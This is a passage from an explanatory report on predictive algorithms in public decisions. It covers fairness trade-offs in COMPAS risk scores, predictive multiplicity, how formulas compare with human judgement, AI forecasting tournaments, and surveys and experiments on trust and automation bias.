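ProPublica concluded from the third and fourth rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups, as the last row shows.

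Both calculations were right. Among Black defendants, 805 had high-risk scores and did not reoffend. ProPublica divided that number by the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, which gives 45%. Northpointe's measure divides it by the 2,174 Black defendants who had high-risk scores, which gives 37%. On the same measure, the figure for White defendants is 41%.

ProPublica made a mistake in building its dataset that raised the overall reoffending rate from the correct 36.2% to 45.1%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). The base rates and the last row of figures in the table are therefore too high. But the mistake hardly affected the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

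### Why the two measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the conflict was unavoidable while the groups had different base rates. Her result uses four quantities:

- *p* is the base rate.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without the event whom the tool flags.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with the event whom the tool misses.
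- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the event.

Suppose there are *N* people. The event happens to *Np* of them, and the tool correctly flags *Np*(1 − FNR). For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by *N*(1 − *p*), the number of people without the event, gives the false positive rate:

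FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Here are two hypothetical groups of 1,200 people, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in both:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 600 | 360 |
| Correct flags (65% of them) | 390 | 234 |
| All flags (correct flags ÷ 0.6) | 650 | 390 |
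| False positives | 260 | 156 |
| People who do not reoffend | 600 | 840 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 19% |

A court could instead insist on equal error rates. If the false positive rate were 30% and the false negative rate 35% in both groups, 68% of flagged people in the first group would reoffend but only 48% in the second. A judge who treated all flagged people alike would then overestimate the risk in the second group.

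Another option is to keep the PPV equal and let the tool miss more reoffenders in one group. Chouldechova calculated that to give Black defendants in Broward the same false positive rate as White defendants at the same PPV, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. She thought it might be better in some cases to let the PPV differ somewhat, for example by setting a different high-risk threshold for each group. That would mean treating two defendants with the same score differently because of their race, which many people would also find unfair.

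Under the identity, the difference in recorded base rates explains only part of the gap in Broward's false positive rates. With equal PPV and equal FNR, it would have made the false positive rate for Black defendants 1.6 times the rate for White defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS at this threshold flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended than of the White defendants who reoffended.

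The gap matters if a high-risk score brings a harsher penalty. If it added ten months to a sentence, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two months more on average than White defendants who would not have. Chouldechova also found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk score were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants after adjusting for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

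A reasonable objection to using false positive rates as the test of fairness is that they depend on who else is in the group. If police began arresting many more low-risk people from one group, most of them would get low scores and not reoffend. The group's false positive rate would fall, but the people who already had high-risk scores would be no better off.

Northpointe's measure has a different weakness because it relies on recorded crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, some of the difference in base rates comes from policing. A high-risk score could then have the same PPV for both groups even though their actual risks of committing a crime differ.

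### A theorem about any set of scores

Chouldechova's identity applies once someone has chosen a threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result about the scores themselves. They considered three conditions:

1. The scores are well calibrated within each group.
2. People who do not have the event get the same average score in both groups.
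3. People who have the event get the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. If *x* is the average score of people without the event and *y* is the average score of people with it, conditions 2 and 3 make *x* and *y* the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate *p*, so *p* = (1 − *p*)*x* + *py*, which rearranges to *p*(1 − *y*) = (1 − *p*)*x*. If *y* is less than 1, only one value of *p* satisfies this equation, and both groups must have that base rate. If *y* equals 1, then *x* must be 0, so everyone with the event scored 1 and everyone else scored 0.

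Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can nearly meet all three conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

The proof makes no assumption about how anyone produces the scores, so it also applies to judges who estimate risk in their heads. This is a strong reply to critics who would reject a tool merely because its error rates are unequal, since judges face the same trade-off. But the proof does not show that judges and the tool make that trade-off in the same way, and the judges' choice is harder to check because they rarely write down a probability.

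### Equally accurate models that disagree

Accuracy leaves open what happens to individuals as well as to groups. Two models can be wrong equally often but about different people, which *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) calls predictive multiplicity. In its simplest example, four models classify 100 cases, divided into four sets of 25. Each model is wrong about a different set and right about the other three. All four are 75% accurate, but any two disagree about 50 cases, and no case gets the same prediction from all four.

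This can easily happen in practice. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that developers choose the data, model type and settings, and that different choices can produce models of similar accuracy. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that even the random seed, an arbitrary number that starts the training process, determined the diagnosis some patients received.

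Accuracy limits how much two models can disagree. When they give opposite yes-or-no predictions about someone, one of them must be wrong, so the share of people they disagree on can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Two models that are each wrong 5% of the time can disagree on at most 10% of people. If each had the error rate of COMPAS in Broward, about 35%, they could disagree on up to roughly 70%.

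The amount of disagreement between similarly accurate models varies a good deal. Using ProPublica's data, Marx and colleagues found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave a different prediction for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one model within that margin would change the prediction.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 101 models on random resamples of COMPAS data and measured how often two of them made the same prediction about the same person. For about half of the people, the chance of this was below 70%, so at least 18 or so of every 100 models predicted the opposite of the majority. For nearly a quarter, it was close to 50%, so the prediction from a randomly chosen model was close to a coin toss.

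In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) found much less disagreement. They studied RisCanvi, a score that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, and built 78 alternative models of similar accuracy from records of past releases. On average, two models agreed on 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. The models weighted the features quite differently but mostly made the same mistakes, and they disagreed mainly about people near the threshold.

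Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements, such as similar error rates across groups, may have ruled out models that would have disagreed more. Another possible reason is that they trained all their models on the same data, whereas Cooper and colleagues resampled theirs. In an experiment with artificial data, Frohnapfel and colleagues made half of the cases impossible to predict. Models trained on one fixed sample tended to agree even about those cases, while models trained on resampled data disagreed. The Catalan figure may therefore make disagreement look rarer than it is.

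Two models could give a person near a threshold scores of 49% and 51%, so reporting the percentage would remove some of the apparent conflict between them. But *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) found that switching to a model that performs almost equally well could change the estimated risk of rearrest by at least 20 percentage points for 5.4% of people. It also found that the choice of model could affect 98% of Hispanic people, compared with 49% of White and 39% of African American people. Cooper and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no difference between racial groups in the COMPAS data.

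A lender cannot justify refusing someone by citing its model's accuracy if an equally accurate model would have approved them. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) quotes the term "crisis of justifiability" for this problem. Human decisions also depend on luck, since another loan officer might have said yes. But an applicant can at least ask for a second officer's opinion, while few applicants know that a second model could exist.

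One remedy is to withhold the prediction when models disagree and leave the case to a person. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) warn that this could send more people from under-represented groups into slower and less consistent manual review. They would rather show the prediction with a warning, though they are unsure whether this would improve decisions.

### Choosing a less harmful model

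Multiplicity also lets institutions look for a less harmful model among many that are equally accurate. Singh and Castillo considered models that scored within 1% of the best on their training measure and looked for those with the smallest differences in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. They then gave each prisoner the lowest risk that any of these models assigned, on the principle that doubt should favour the person facing punishment.

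They tested this rule on 1,881 people released in 2019, alongside RisCanvi and CatBoost, a more complex model that an outside audit had recommended:

| | RisCanvi | CatBoost | Lowest-risk rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.5% | 63.6% | 71.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 55.3% | 70.7% | 70.6% |
| False positive rate | 5.2% | 46.6% | 27.8% |
| False negative rate | 84.3% | 12.1% | 31.1% |
| Largest gap in false positive rates between groups | 7.5 points | 11.4 points | 0.5 points |

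Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of reoffenders a model correctly flags and the share of other people it correctly clears. The lowest-risk rule matches CatBoost on this measure and almost eliminates the gap in false positive rates. Anyone who chose CatBoost for its balanced accuracy would therefore accept a much larger gap for no gain on that measure.

RisCanvi and the lowest-risk rule have almost the same overall accuracy, but RisCanvi misses most reoffenders. In this test, the lowest-risk rule would miss about 290 fewer reoffenders than RisCanvi but wrongly flag about 300 more people. Someone who thinks an unnecessary year in prison is much worse than a missed reoffender might therefore prefer RisCanvi.

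The lowest-risk rule might also do less well elsewhere. Because it takes five years to confirm that someone has not reoffended, the training data for later years included only people who had reoffended. About 55% of the training cases were reoffenders, compared with 29% of the test cases. The models therefore probably overestimated risk, and taking the lowest estimate helped to correct this. The rule would also be a poor choice for a score that allocates help, since it would deny help to people whose risk is uncertain.

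### Predictions that change the outcome

Another difficulty is that officials who act on a score can affect whether the prediction comes true. Researchers call such predictions performative. In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin discuss an employment service that predicts who will remain out of work and has a limited number of training places. Some policymakers want to reserve these places for people at moderate risk because they expect those at high risk to fail anyway.

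Suppose that 70 of every 100 high-risk people would remain unemployed without training, but only 40 with it. If the agency denies them training, a predicted risk of 70% will look perfectly calibrated. If the prediction leads the agency to train them, it will look badly wrong because the training helped 30 of them, so validation would favour the worse policy of denying training.

In the earlier example of pneumonia patients with asthma, by contrast, acting on the prediction would make it false. If doctors sent these patients home because of their low predicted risk, more of them would die, and the hospital would at least discover its mistake. Zezulka and Genin consider self-fulfilling predictions of high risk more insidious because officials may take the predictions' accuracy as proof that the outcome was inevitable. In Swiss records, they found that high-risk workers had been less likely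 to get the most effective training, though they stood to benefit most from it.

They recommend predicting what would happen to a person under each available decision. Policymakers who wanted efficiency and those who wanted to help the worst off could then have seen that training high-risk workers served both aims. The recommendation is good in principle, but without a randomised trial the predictions depend on assumptions like those in the earlier child-welfare example.

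### Outcomes that nobody sees

Statisticians call the missing outcomes of refused borrowers and detained defendants the selective labels problem. It can hide a large error. Suppose 1,000 applicants look identical in a lender's database. Loan officers meet them and approve the 600 who seem most reliable, and 60 of those default. A model trained on the records will estimate a 10% risk for the whole group, and checking it against the lender's other approved loans will appear to confirm the figure. If 120 of the 400 refused applicants would also have defaulted, the true rate is 18%. The records alone are consistent with any rate from 6%, if all 400 would have repaid, to 46%, if none would have.

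A larger database of approved loans wouldn't narrow that range. The lender could narrow it, at some cost, by approving a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. A court can't easily release defendants at random, but if it assigns cases to judges at random, researchers can compare the defendants of lenient and strict judges. This helps only with defendants whom some judges would release and others would detain.

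The missing outcomes also affect the argument about fairness. Calculating a false positive rate requires knowing who would not have reoffended, including among people in jail. If a court detains many defendants with high scores, the rate among those it releases may differ considerably from the rate among all defendants.

### What an office has to measure

The proofs show that these problems can occur, but how large they are depends on local facts. If the base rates in the worked example were 31% and 29%, the false positive rates would be 19.5% and 17.7%, a gap that might matter less than other faults in the system. Similarly, Singh and Castillo derived the lowest possible average agreement among a set of models, given how often each is wrong. For 78 models that are each wrong 30% of the time, that minimum is 57%, far below the 91% they observed in Catalonia.

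An office with its own outcome records can calculate error rates by group, at least for people whose outcomes it knows. If it also has the training data, it can estimate how often models disagree by training many of them on resampled data. In Frohnapfel and colleagues' artificial example, 200 models gave a good approximation. An office that bought its score from a company may need the company's help to do this.

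Measuring whether predictions lead to better outcomes is harder, and results elsewhere are a poor guide. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which data-driven advising raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. It also cites a study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout, which suggested that the system had little or no effect on students' success. The Wisconsin study was observational and the two programmes served different students, so comparing them doesn't show which design is better. A school considering a similar system would need to compare students who receive the extra support with similar students who do not.

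## How well algorithms predict, compared with people and simple rules

The usual alternative to a predictive score is an expert's judgement. Researchers have compared experts with formulas for more than seventy years, and the formulas have usually predicted at least as well. This is the strongest evidence for trusting scores, but most of it concerns very simple formulas, and complicated formulas are often only slightly better than simple ones.

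### Experts and formulas

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether professionals predict better by thinking a case over or by putting the facts into a formula. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, by Grove and Meehl, calls these the clinical and mechanical methods. The clinical method includes discussing the case with colleagues. For the 1954 book, Meehl found about 20 studies that allowed a comparison, on matters such as success in training and reoffending on parole. The formula did at least as well as the professionals in nearly all of them.

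Later research found similar results. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, combined the results of 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians' predictions. Mechanical predictions were substantially more accurate in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the two methods were about equal in most of the others. Clinicians did better in no more than 5% of studies, according to *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

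Statisticians normally calculate how much weight each factor in a formula deserves. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes instead gave every factor the same weight, or chose weights at random and made sure only that each counted in the right direction. One of his examples predicted whether a couple were happy by subtracting how often they quarrelled from how often they made love. These crude formulas still tended to predict outcomes such as students' grades better than experts did. Dawes thought people are good at choosing which facts matter but bad at combining them.

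Meehl allowed for exceptions. If a formula predicts that a man will probably go to the cinema tonight, someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Overriding a formula improves predictions only if experts can tell facts that matter this much from facts that merely seem important, and the studies suggest they often can't.

This evidence is a good reason to prefer a formula to unaided judgement. But most of these formulas were short equations or tables that anyone could check by hand, so their success does little to show that an institution should accept a formula nobody can examine.

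### Judges and a bail algorithm

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues tested a more complex model against judges. They used New York City records from 2008 to 2013 on more than 750,000 defendants whom a judge had to release or jail before trial. Their model combined many decision trees and used each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record.

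One way the researchers got round the missing outcomes of jailed defendants was to compare lenient and strict judges, to whom the courts had assigned cases more or less at random. Suppose that lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80:

1. Take the 90 whom the lenient judges released, whose later behaviour is on record.
2. Let the algorithm choose the 10 riskiest of them to jail.
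3. Compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judges released.

Both approaches now jail 20 of every 100 defendants, and the two sets of defendants were similar to begin with. If the 80 released by the algorithm commit fewer offences than the 80 released by the strict judges, the algorithm's selection was better.

The best-known results come from a simulation of a citywide policy. If the algorithm had jailed as many people as the judges did, crime would have fallen by up to 24.7%, or the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly meant failing to appear in court, the only risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law. But every category of crime, including violent crime, fell in the simulation, and so did racial disparities.

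Evidence for an opaque score is rarely stronger than this, because the gains are large and the researchers tried to account for the missing outcomes. But the citywide figures depend on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved, based on similar people whom judges released. They also assume that the algorithm makes the decision, whereas a real judge could ignore it. And since the judges set a low standard, the comparison with them doesn't show whether a much simpler rule would have done nearly as well.

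### COMPAS, lay people and a two-variable rule

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, made that simpler comparison for COMPAS, the score at the centre of the ProPublica dispute. They recruited 400 people online and gave each 50 short descriptions of real defendants, including details such as age, sex, current charge and previous offences. Participants predicted who would reoffend within two years and were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions also nearly matched COMPAS, which Dressel and Farid described as having 137 features.

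equivant, the maker of COMPAS, disputed the last figure. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* states that most of the 137 items concern a person's needs and are not used in the risk score. If so, Dressel and Farid exaggerated how much information the score ignores or wastes. But it would also be less surprising that two facts could predict as well as the score, and buyers would have less reason to think that a long questionnaire produces a better prediction.

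A more serious objection is that the experiment made prediction unusually easy for people. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, point out that participants saw only a few highly predictive facts and learned after every answer whether they had been right. Judges have long files and may never learn whether a defendant reoffended. Also, nearly half of the defendants in the experiment had reoffended, whereas many courts have to predict much rarer outcomes.

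Lin and colleagues varied these conditions with 645 online participants. When they copied the original set-up, they got nearly the same result, with people right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. They then asked about violent reoffending, which had a base rate of 11%. COMPAS was right 89% of the time. Participants who got feedback were right 83% of the time, and those who didn't were right 60% of the time, even though the researchers had repeatedly told everyone the base rate.

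Predicting that nobody would reoffend would also have scored 89%, which makes that result less impressive. The participants did badly mainly because they predicted far too much violence. Regular feedback might correct that habit in judges too.

A better test is whether people can pick out those at highest risk. Lin and colleagues tested this on two groups under supervision in the community. They gave some participants descriptions based on ten factors from an existing tool, the LSI-R, including drug use and employment. They also fitted their own simple statistical model to the same factors. The table shows what percentage of the people who reoffended were in the half of each group ranked riskiest, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

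| Group | Participants without feedback | LSI-R | Simple statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midwestern state, 29% rearrested | 57% | 62% | 66% |
| Southwestern state, 9% returned to prison | 58% | 74% | 80% |

With only the basic facts, people and models ranked defendants about equally well. Extra facts improved the models' rankings but hardly changed people's. That fits Dawes's view that people are bad at combining information.

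According to Scientific American, Dressel and Farid's team contested the new results. Both studies are limited because their participants were not judges, although Lin and colleagues cite other research in which statistical tools also beat judges and correctional officers. On balance, the later experiment restores the old finding that formulas predict better than people under realistic conditions. The best results in the table came from a standard statistical model with about a dozen inputs, so the experiment doesn't show that the formula has to be complicated.

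It also does not show that the formula is accurate enough for any particular use. Roughly 176 of the 1,954 people in the southwestern group went back to prison. At the rates in the table, the half that the best model rated riskiest would include about 141 of them, compared with 102 in the half that the participants rated riskiest. The model's half would also include more than 800 people who stayed out of prison. An agency might reasonably offer everyone in that half some extra help, but it would need much better predictions to justify locking them up.

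### A contest to predict children's lives

A sophisticated model might do much better with a richer record than the COMPAS inputs. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) tested this with the Fragile Families Challenge in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The data came from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Interviewers had spoken to parents and teachers, visited the families' homes, and interviewed and tested the children.

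Researchers got 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and perseverance, the family's material hardship, whether it had faced eviction, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. The organisers released the outcomes for half of the families to train the models and kept the rest for scoring. In the end, 160 teams submitted valid predictions.

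The measure of success was *R*², which compares a model's errors with those of someone who predicts the average for everybody:

*R*² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from predicting the average)

A perfect model has an *R*² of 1, and a model that does no better than predicting the average has an *R*² of 0. The best submissions scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because *R*² uses squared errors, a score of 0.2 cuts the typical error by only about 11% (√0.8 ≈ 0.89), and a score of 0.05 cuts it by less than 3%.

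A much simpler model, the organisers' benchmark, achieved most of that small gain. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. It did only slightly worse than the winning entries and better than many of the others.

The teams used different methods, but their predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. The predictions tended to be wrong for the same families, especially those in which something unusual had happened. For example, the models did well on families who were not evicted but badly on evicted families, which are the ones an office trying to prevent evictions needs to find.

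Salganik and colleagues say that six outcomes from one survey can't settle how predictable lives are in general. Government records might contain more useful information, or the organisers might have happened to choose outcomes that are unusually hard to predict. They advise policymakers to check whether a complex model beats a simple one in their own setting, and whether any improvement is worth the extra work of building, testing and understanding it.

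### More outcomes, more people and newer models

Two studies from 2026 address these objections. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same families but predicted 484 outcomes at age 15, from school suspensions to household income. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. Most outcomes were still hard to predict, so the original six outcomes were not just an unlucky choice. Some were much more predictable than others, but even for those the best models usually did little better than a simple procedure. The study used standard methods and a fairly small sample of 2,121 families, so it doesn't show whether newer models with far more data would succeed.

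*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that gave researchers far more data. Its 147 participants worked in teams, using information up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. Some used a survey of 1,382 people. A selected group also had access to government registers covering about 6 million people, including data on their work, homes, families and social networks.

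The contest scored models by F1, which combines the share of actual parents that a model finds (*r*) with the share of its positive predictions that are correct (*c*). F1 equals 2*rc*/(*r* + *c*), so it is high only when both shares are high.

| Method | F1 with the survey | F1 with the registers |
|---|---|---|
| A few demographic facts, such as age, partnership and existing children | 0.25 | 0.19 |
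| The person's own stated intention to have children | 0.64 | Not in the registers |
| Language model and transformer trained on life histories | Not entered | 0.57 |
| Best model, a combination of decision trees | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Estimated upper limit | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

Complexity did improve predictions, since the best models scored about three times as high as the demographic baseline. But the two newer methods, a language model and a transformer that treats a life as a sequence of events, did not beat the decision trees. Data on more people would probably not have helped much either, because the gains became marginal after about 100,000 training cases and the registers supplied 4 million.

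The most useful information was people's answers to one survey question about whether and when they intended to have children. That question alone predicted better than every register model, and only 38% of the survey models improved on it. Part of the survey's advantage arose because more of its respondents had children. When Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the best survey score fell to 0.63, still no worse than the best register score.

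An employment service or a university could ask people about their plans before it buys a model. Asking is less helpful for fraud or bail, where people have an obvious reason to hide their intentions.

The upper limit in the table estimates the best score any model could reach, given the role of chance. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which age, partnership and intentions decided everything except the luck of conception, miscarriage and failed contraception. Even a model given all the relevant facts could not reach an F1 of 1 in this simulation. The actual models scored well below the limit, so better data or methods might still improve them. But the limit accounts only for biological luck, and other chance events, such as meeting a partner, may lower it further.

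The best register model correctly identified 64% of the people who had a child, but 45% of those it predicted would have one did not. That might be accurate enough for planning nursery places. An employer who used it to avoid hiring future parents would often be wrong about individual applicants, and the practice would be objectionable even if the predictions were right.

### Forecasts of public events

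AI has done much better at forecasting public events. *FutureEval*, from the forecasting website Metaculus, describes tournaments in which developers' bots compete on questions about science, politics, technology and other subjects. A typical question was how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. Metaculus also asks a team of professional forecasters to answer some of the questions.

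In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals beat a team of the best bots by about 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. Because results varied so much from question to question, the summer gap was too small to distinguish from chance (*p* = 0.935), though this doesn't prove that the two teams are equally good.

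Bots have also won against a wider field. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot called laertes led the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, on 20 August with 661 points, ahead of a human with 621. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems held the top two places when the Cup ended in September. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

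These results compare AI with people, so they don't show that either can forecast every sort of event well. They also don't apply to AI forecasters in general. Wilson also found that a team of all 274 bots did about 12 points per question worse than the professionals, and that four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. An institution that heard about the tie and bought an arbitrary bot could end up with a poor one, so it would have to check that bot's own record.

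### What a public record can test

People can score a forecasting bot without understanding how it works. Metaculus publishes a question, records each forecast before the answer is known, and calculates the score afterwards. The developer therefore can't leave out failed forecasts or change the question to suit the answer.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance can expect a score of 0.16 by saying so (0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8²), 0.20 by claiming to be certain it will happen, and 0.25 by saying 50%. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, and overconfidence worsens their scores over many questions.

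A public record also lets outsiders check conclusions drawn from it. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) compared AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records. A month later, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) recalculated part of the results. For questions taken from prediction markets, the benchmark gives forecasters the current market price. Dominus found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested scored worse than that price, and that none reliably beat it. A program that copied the price would have outscored those 442, so success on these questions may be weak evidence of a model's own ability to forecast. Dominus could make this criticism, which covers only part of the benchmark, without seeing how any of the models work.

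Checking forecasts against what happened is a form of scrutiny that an opaque system can pass. It works well for public events because the forecast usually has little effect on the outcome, everyone eventually sees the outcome, and the forecast is directly about what people want to know.

Scores about individuals rarely meet these conditions. Courts and welfare offices often have no reliable outcome to check the scores against. When an outcome is available, it can take years to arrive, and privacy law often prevents outsiders from seeing it. Liu and colleagues observe that developers test most such systems for accuracy on data from elsewhere, and that buyers often can't rely on a vendor's figures for their own population. Few institutions require a vendor to compete with a rival model or a simple rule on the same cases.

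The contests on American families and Dutch births came closest to a public record of predictions about individual lives. The organisers chose the outcomes in advance, kept some of them hidden, and scored everyone in the same way. The models' modest performance there is better evidence of how well algorithms can predict individual outcomes than the success of bots on public questions.

An institution could run a similar test on its own cases by giving its algorithm's scores to an outside body before anyone acts on them, tracking a random sample of cases until their outcomes are known, and publishing the results beside those of a two- or four-variable rule. DWP already has much of what it would need in its random control group, but it would also have to record whether each claim was really fraudulent.

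## Surveys and laboratory experiments on how far people trust algorithms

People trust an algorithm too much if they rely on it more than its accuracy justifies, and too little if they ignore advice that would have improved their decisions. Attitude surveys alone cannot test whether society trusts algorithms too much, because they don't measure how often an algorithm is right or what people do when it is wrong. Both are easiest to measure in a laboratory, where researchers can plant the errors themselves.

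### What people say and what they do

Surveys show little sign that people trust AI blindly. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a University of Melbourne study that the accounting firm KPMG helped to fund. Of these, 54% were wary of trusting AI, although 72% accepted its use. They also asked employees how much weight AI should have when managers decide on matters such as hiring, promotion and pay. The largest group, 45%, wanted AI to have a quarter of the weight, while 14% wanted no AI at all and 12% wanted AI to have more weight than humans.

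Employees who already used AI at work described less caution. Two thirds (66%) said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes because of it. These answers conflict less with the figures on trust than they seem to, because they come from people who use AI, while the trust figures cover the whole public. People also had more confidence in AI's technical ability than in its safety or its effects on society, so someone can worry about those effects and still expect a useful answer.

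The 66% combines 24% who had rarely relied on unchecked output with 42% who had done so at least sometimes. Most of these employees used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, so the figure doesn't show how a caseworker treats a risk score. Skipping the check isn't always a mistake either, since someone who asks a chatbot for a synonym loses little if the answer is poor. However, Gillespie and colleagues warn that people may under-report careless habits even in an anonymous survey.

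### Benefit claimants and everyone else

The people a system would affect may view it differently from society as a whole. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes three surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose whether human officials or AI should decide benefit claims. Officials would take longer, for example eight weeks, while AI would be faster but carry a 5–30% higher risk of wrongly rejecting a claim. Many people would accept a small loss of accuracy for a shorter wait, but benefit recipients were considerably more reluctant than others to choose AI.

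About 20% of the American participants received benefits, as in the population, so people without benefits as a group count four times as much as claimants in an average of all answers. People without benefits overestimated how much claimants would trust AI, even when the researchers paid for accurate guesses, while claimants understood the other group's views better. An official who has never claimed benefits could sincerely believe that claimants would welcome a system they would reject.

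The claimants' reluctance is not necessarily irrational. If wrongly rejected, they would lose income they may depend on, although they would also gain the most from a quick decision. In Britain, many participants preferred human caseworkers even if AI were just as fast and accurate, so better performance alone would not persuade them. Telling people they could appeal to a human official increased trust only slightly, but the appeal was hypothetical, and people might respond differently to one they had seen succeed.

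### Accuracy or explanation

Nussberger and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 participants. People generally wanted AI to be explainable, especially when the stakes were high or a resource was scarce. But when they had to choose between accuracy and explainability, they put accuracy first in those same situations.

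For *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer and colleagues (2021) convened two citizens' juries, in which ordinary people heard evidence and deliberated before reaching a view. The jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and allocating kidneys, but thought explanation at least as important for screening job applicants and selecting offenders for rehabilitation. They argued that explanations help people to improve their prospects and help others to find bias. The juries were too small to represent a country, but their reasons help explain the difference, since a rejected applicant needs to know what to do before applying again, while a stroke patient mainly needs the right treatment.

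Participants in both studies could take each system's accuracy as given. Real claimants and patients cannot, so people who would choose accuracy over an explanation still need someone to check that the system is accurate.

### Measuring automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's recommendations, or to stop looking for problems it did not flag, despite contrary evidence. In an early demonstration, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave participants a simulated flying task. Some had the help of a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and participants without it did better at monitoring.

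Participants with the computer made errors of omission, missing events it had not flagged. They also made errors of commission, following its recommendation even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. A benefits officer would make an error of omission by approving a fraudulent claim because the software had not flagged it, and an error of commission by refusing an honest claim because the software had flagged it.

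If someone gives a wrong answer after wrong advice, the advice may not be to blame, since they might have made the same mistake alone. One way to separate the two possibilities is as follows:

1. Ask the person to judge a case without help.
2. Show them the algorithm's advice and ask them to judge again.
3. Count the cases in which the first judgement was right, the advice was wrong and the person abandoned the right answer for the wrong one.

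In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used this method with 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images with help from a real AI program, which was highly accurate on about half of them. Rosbach and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a form of DNA sequencing.

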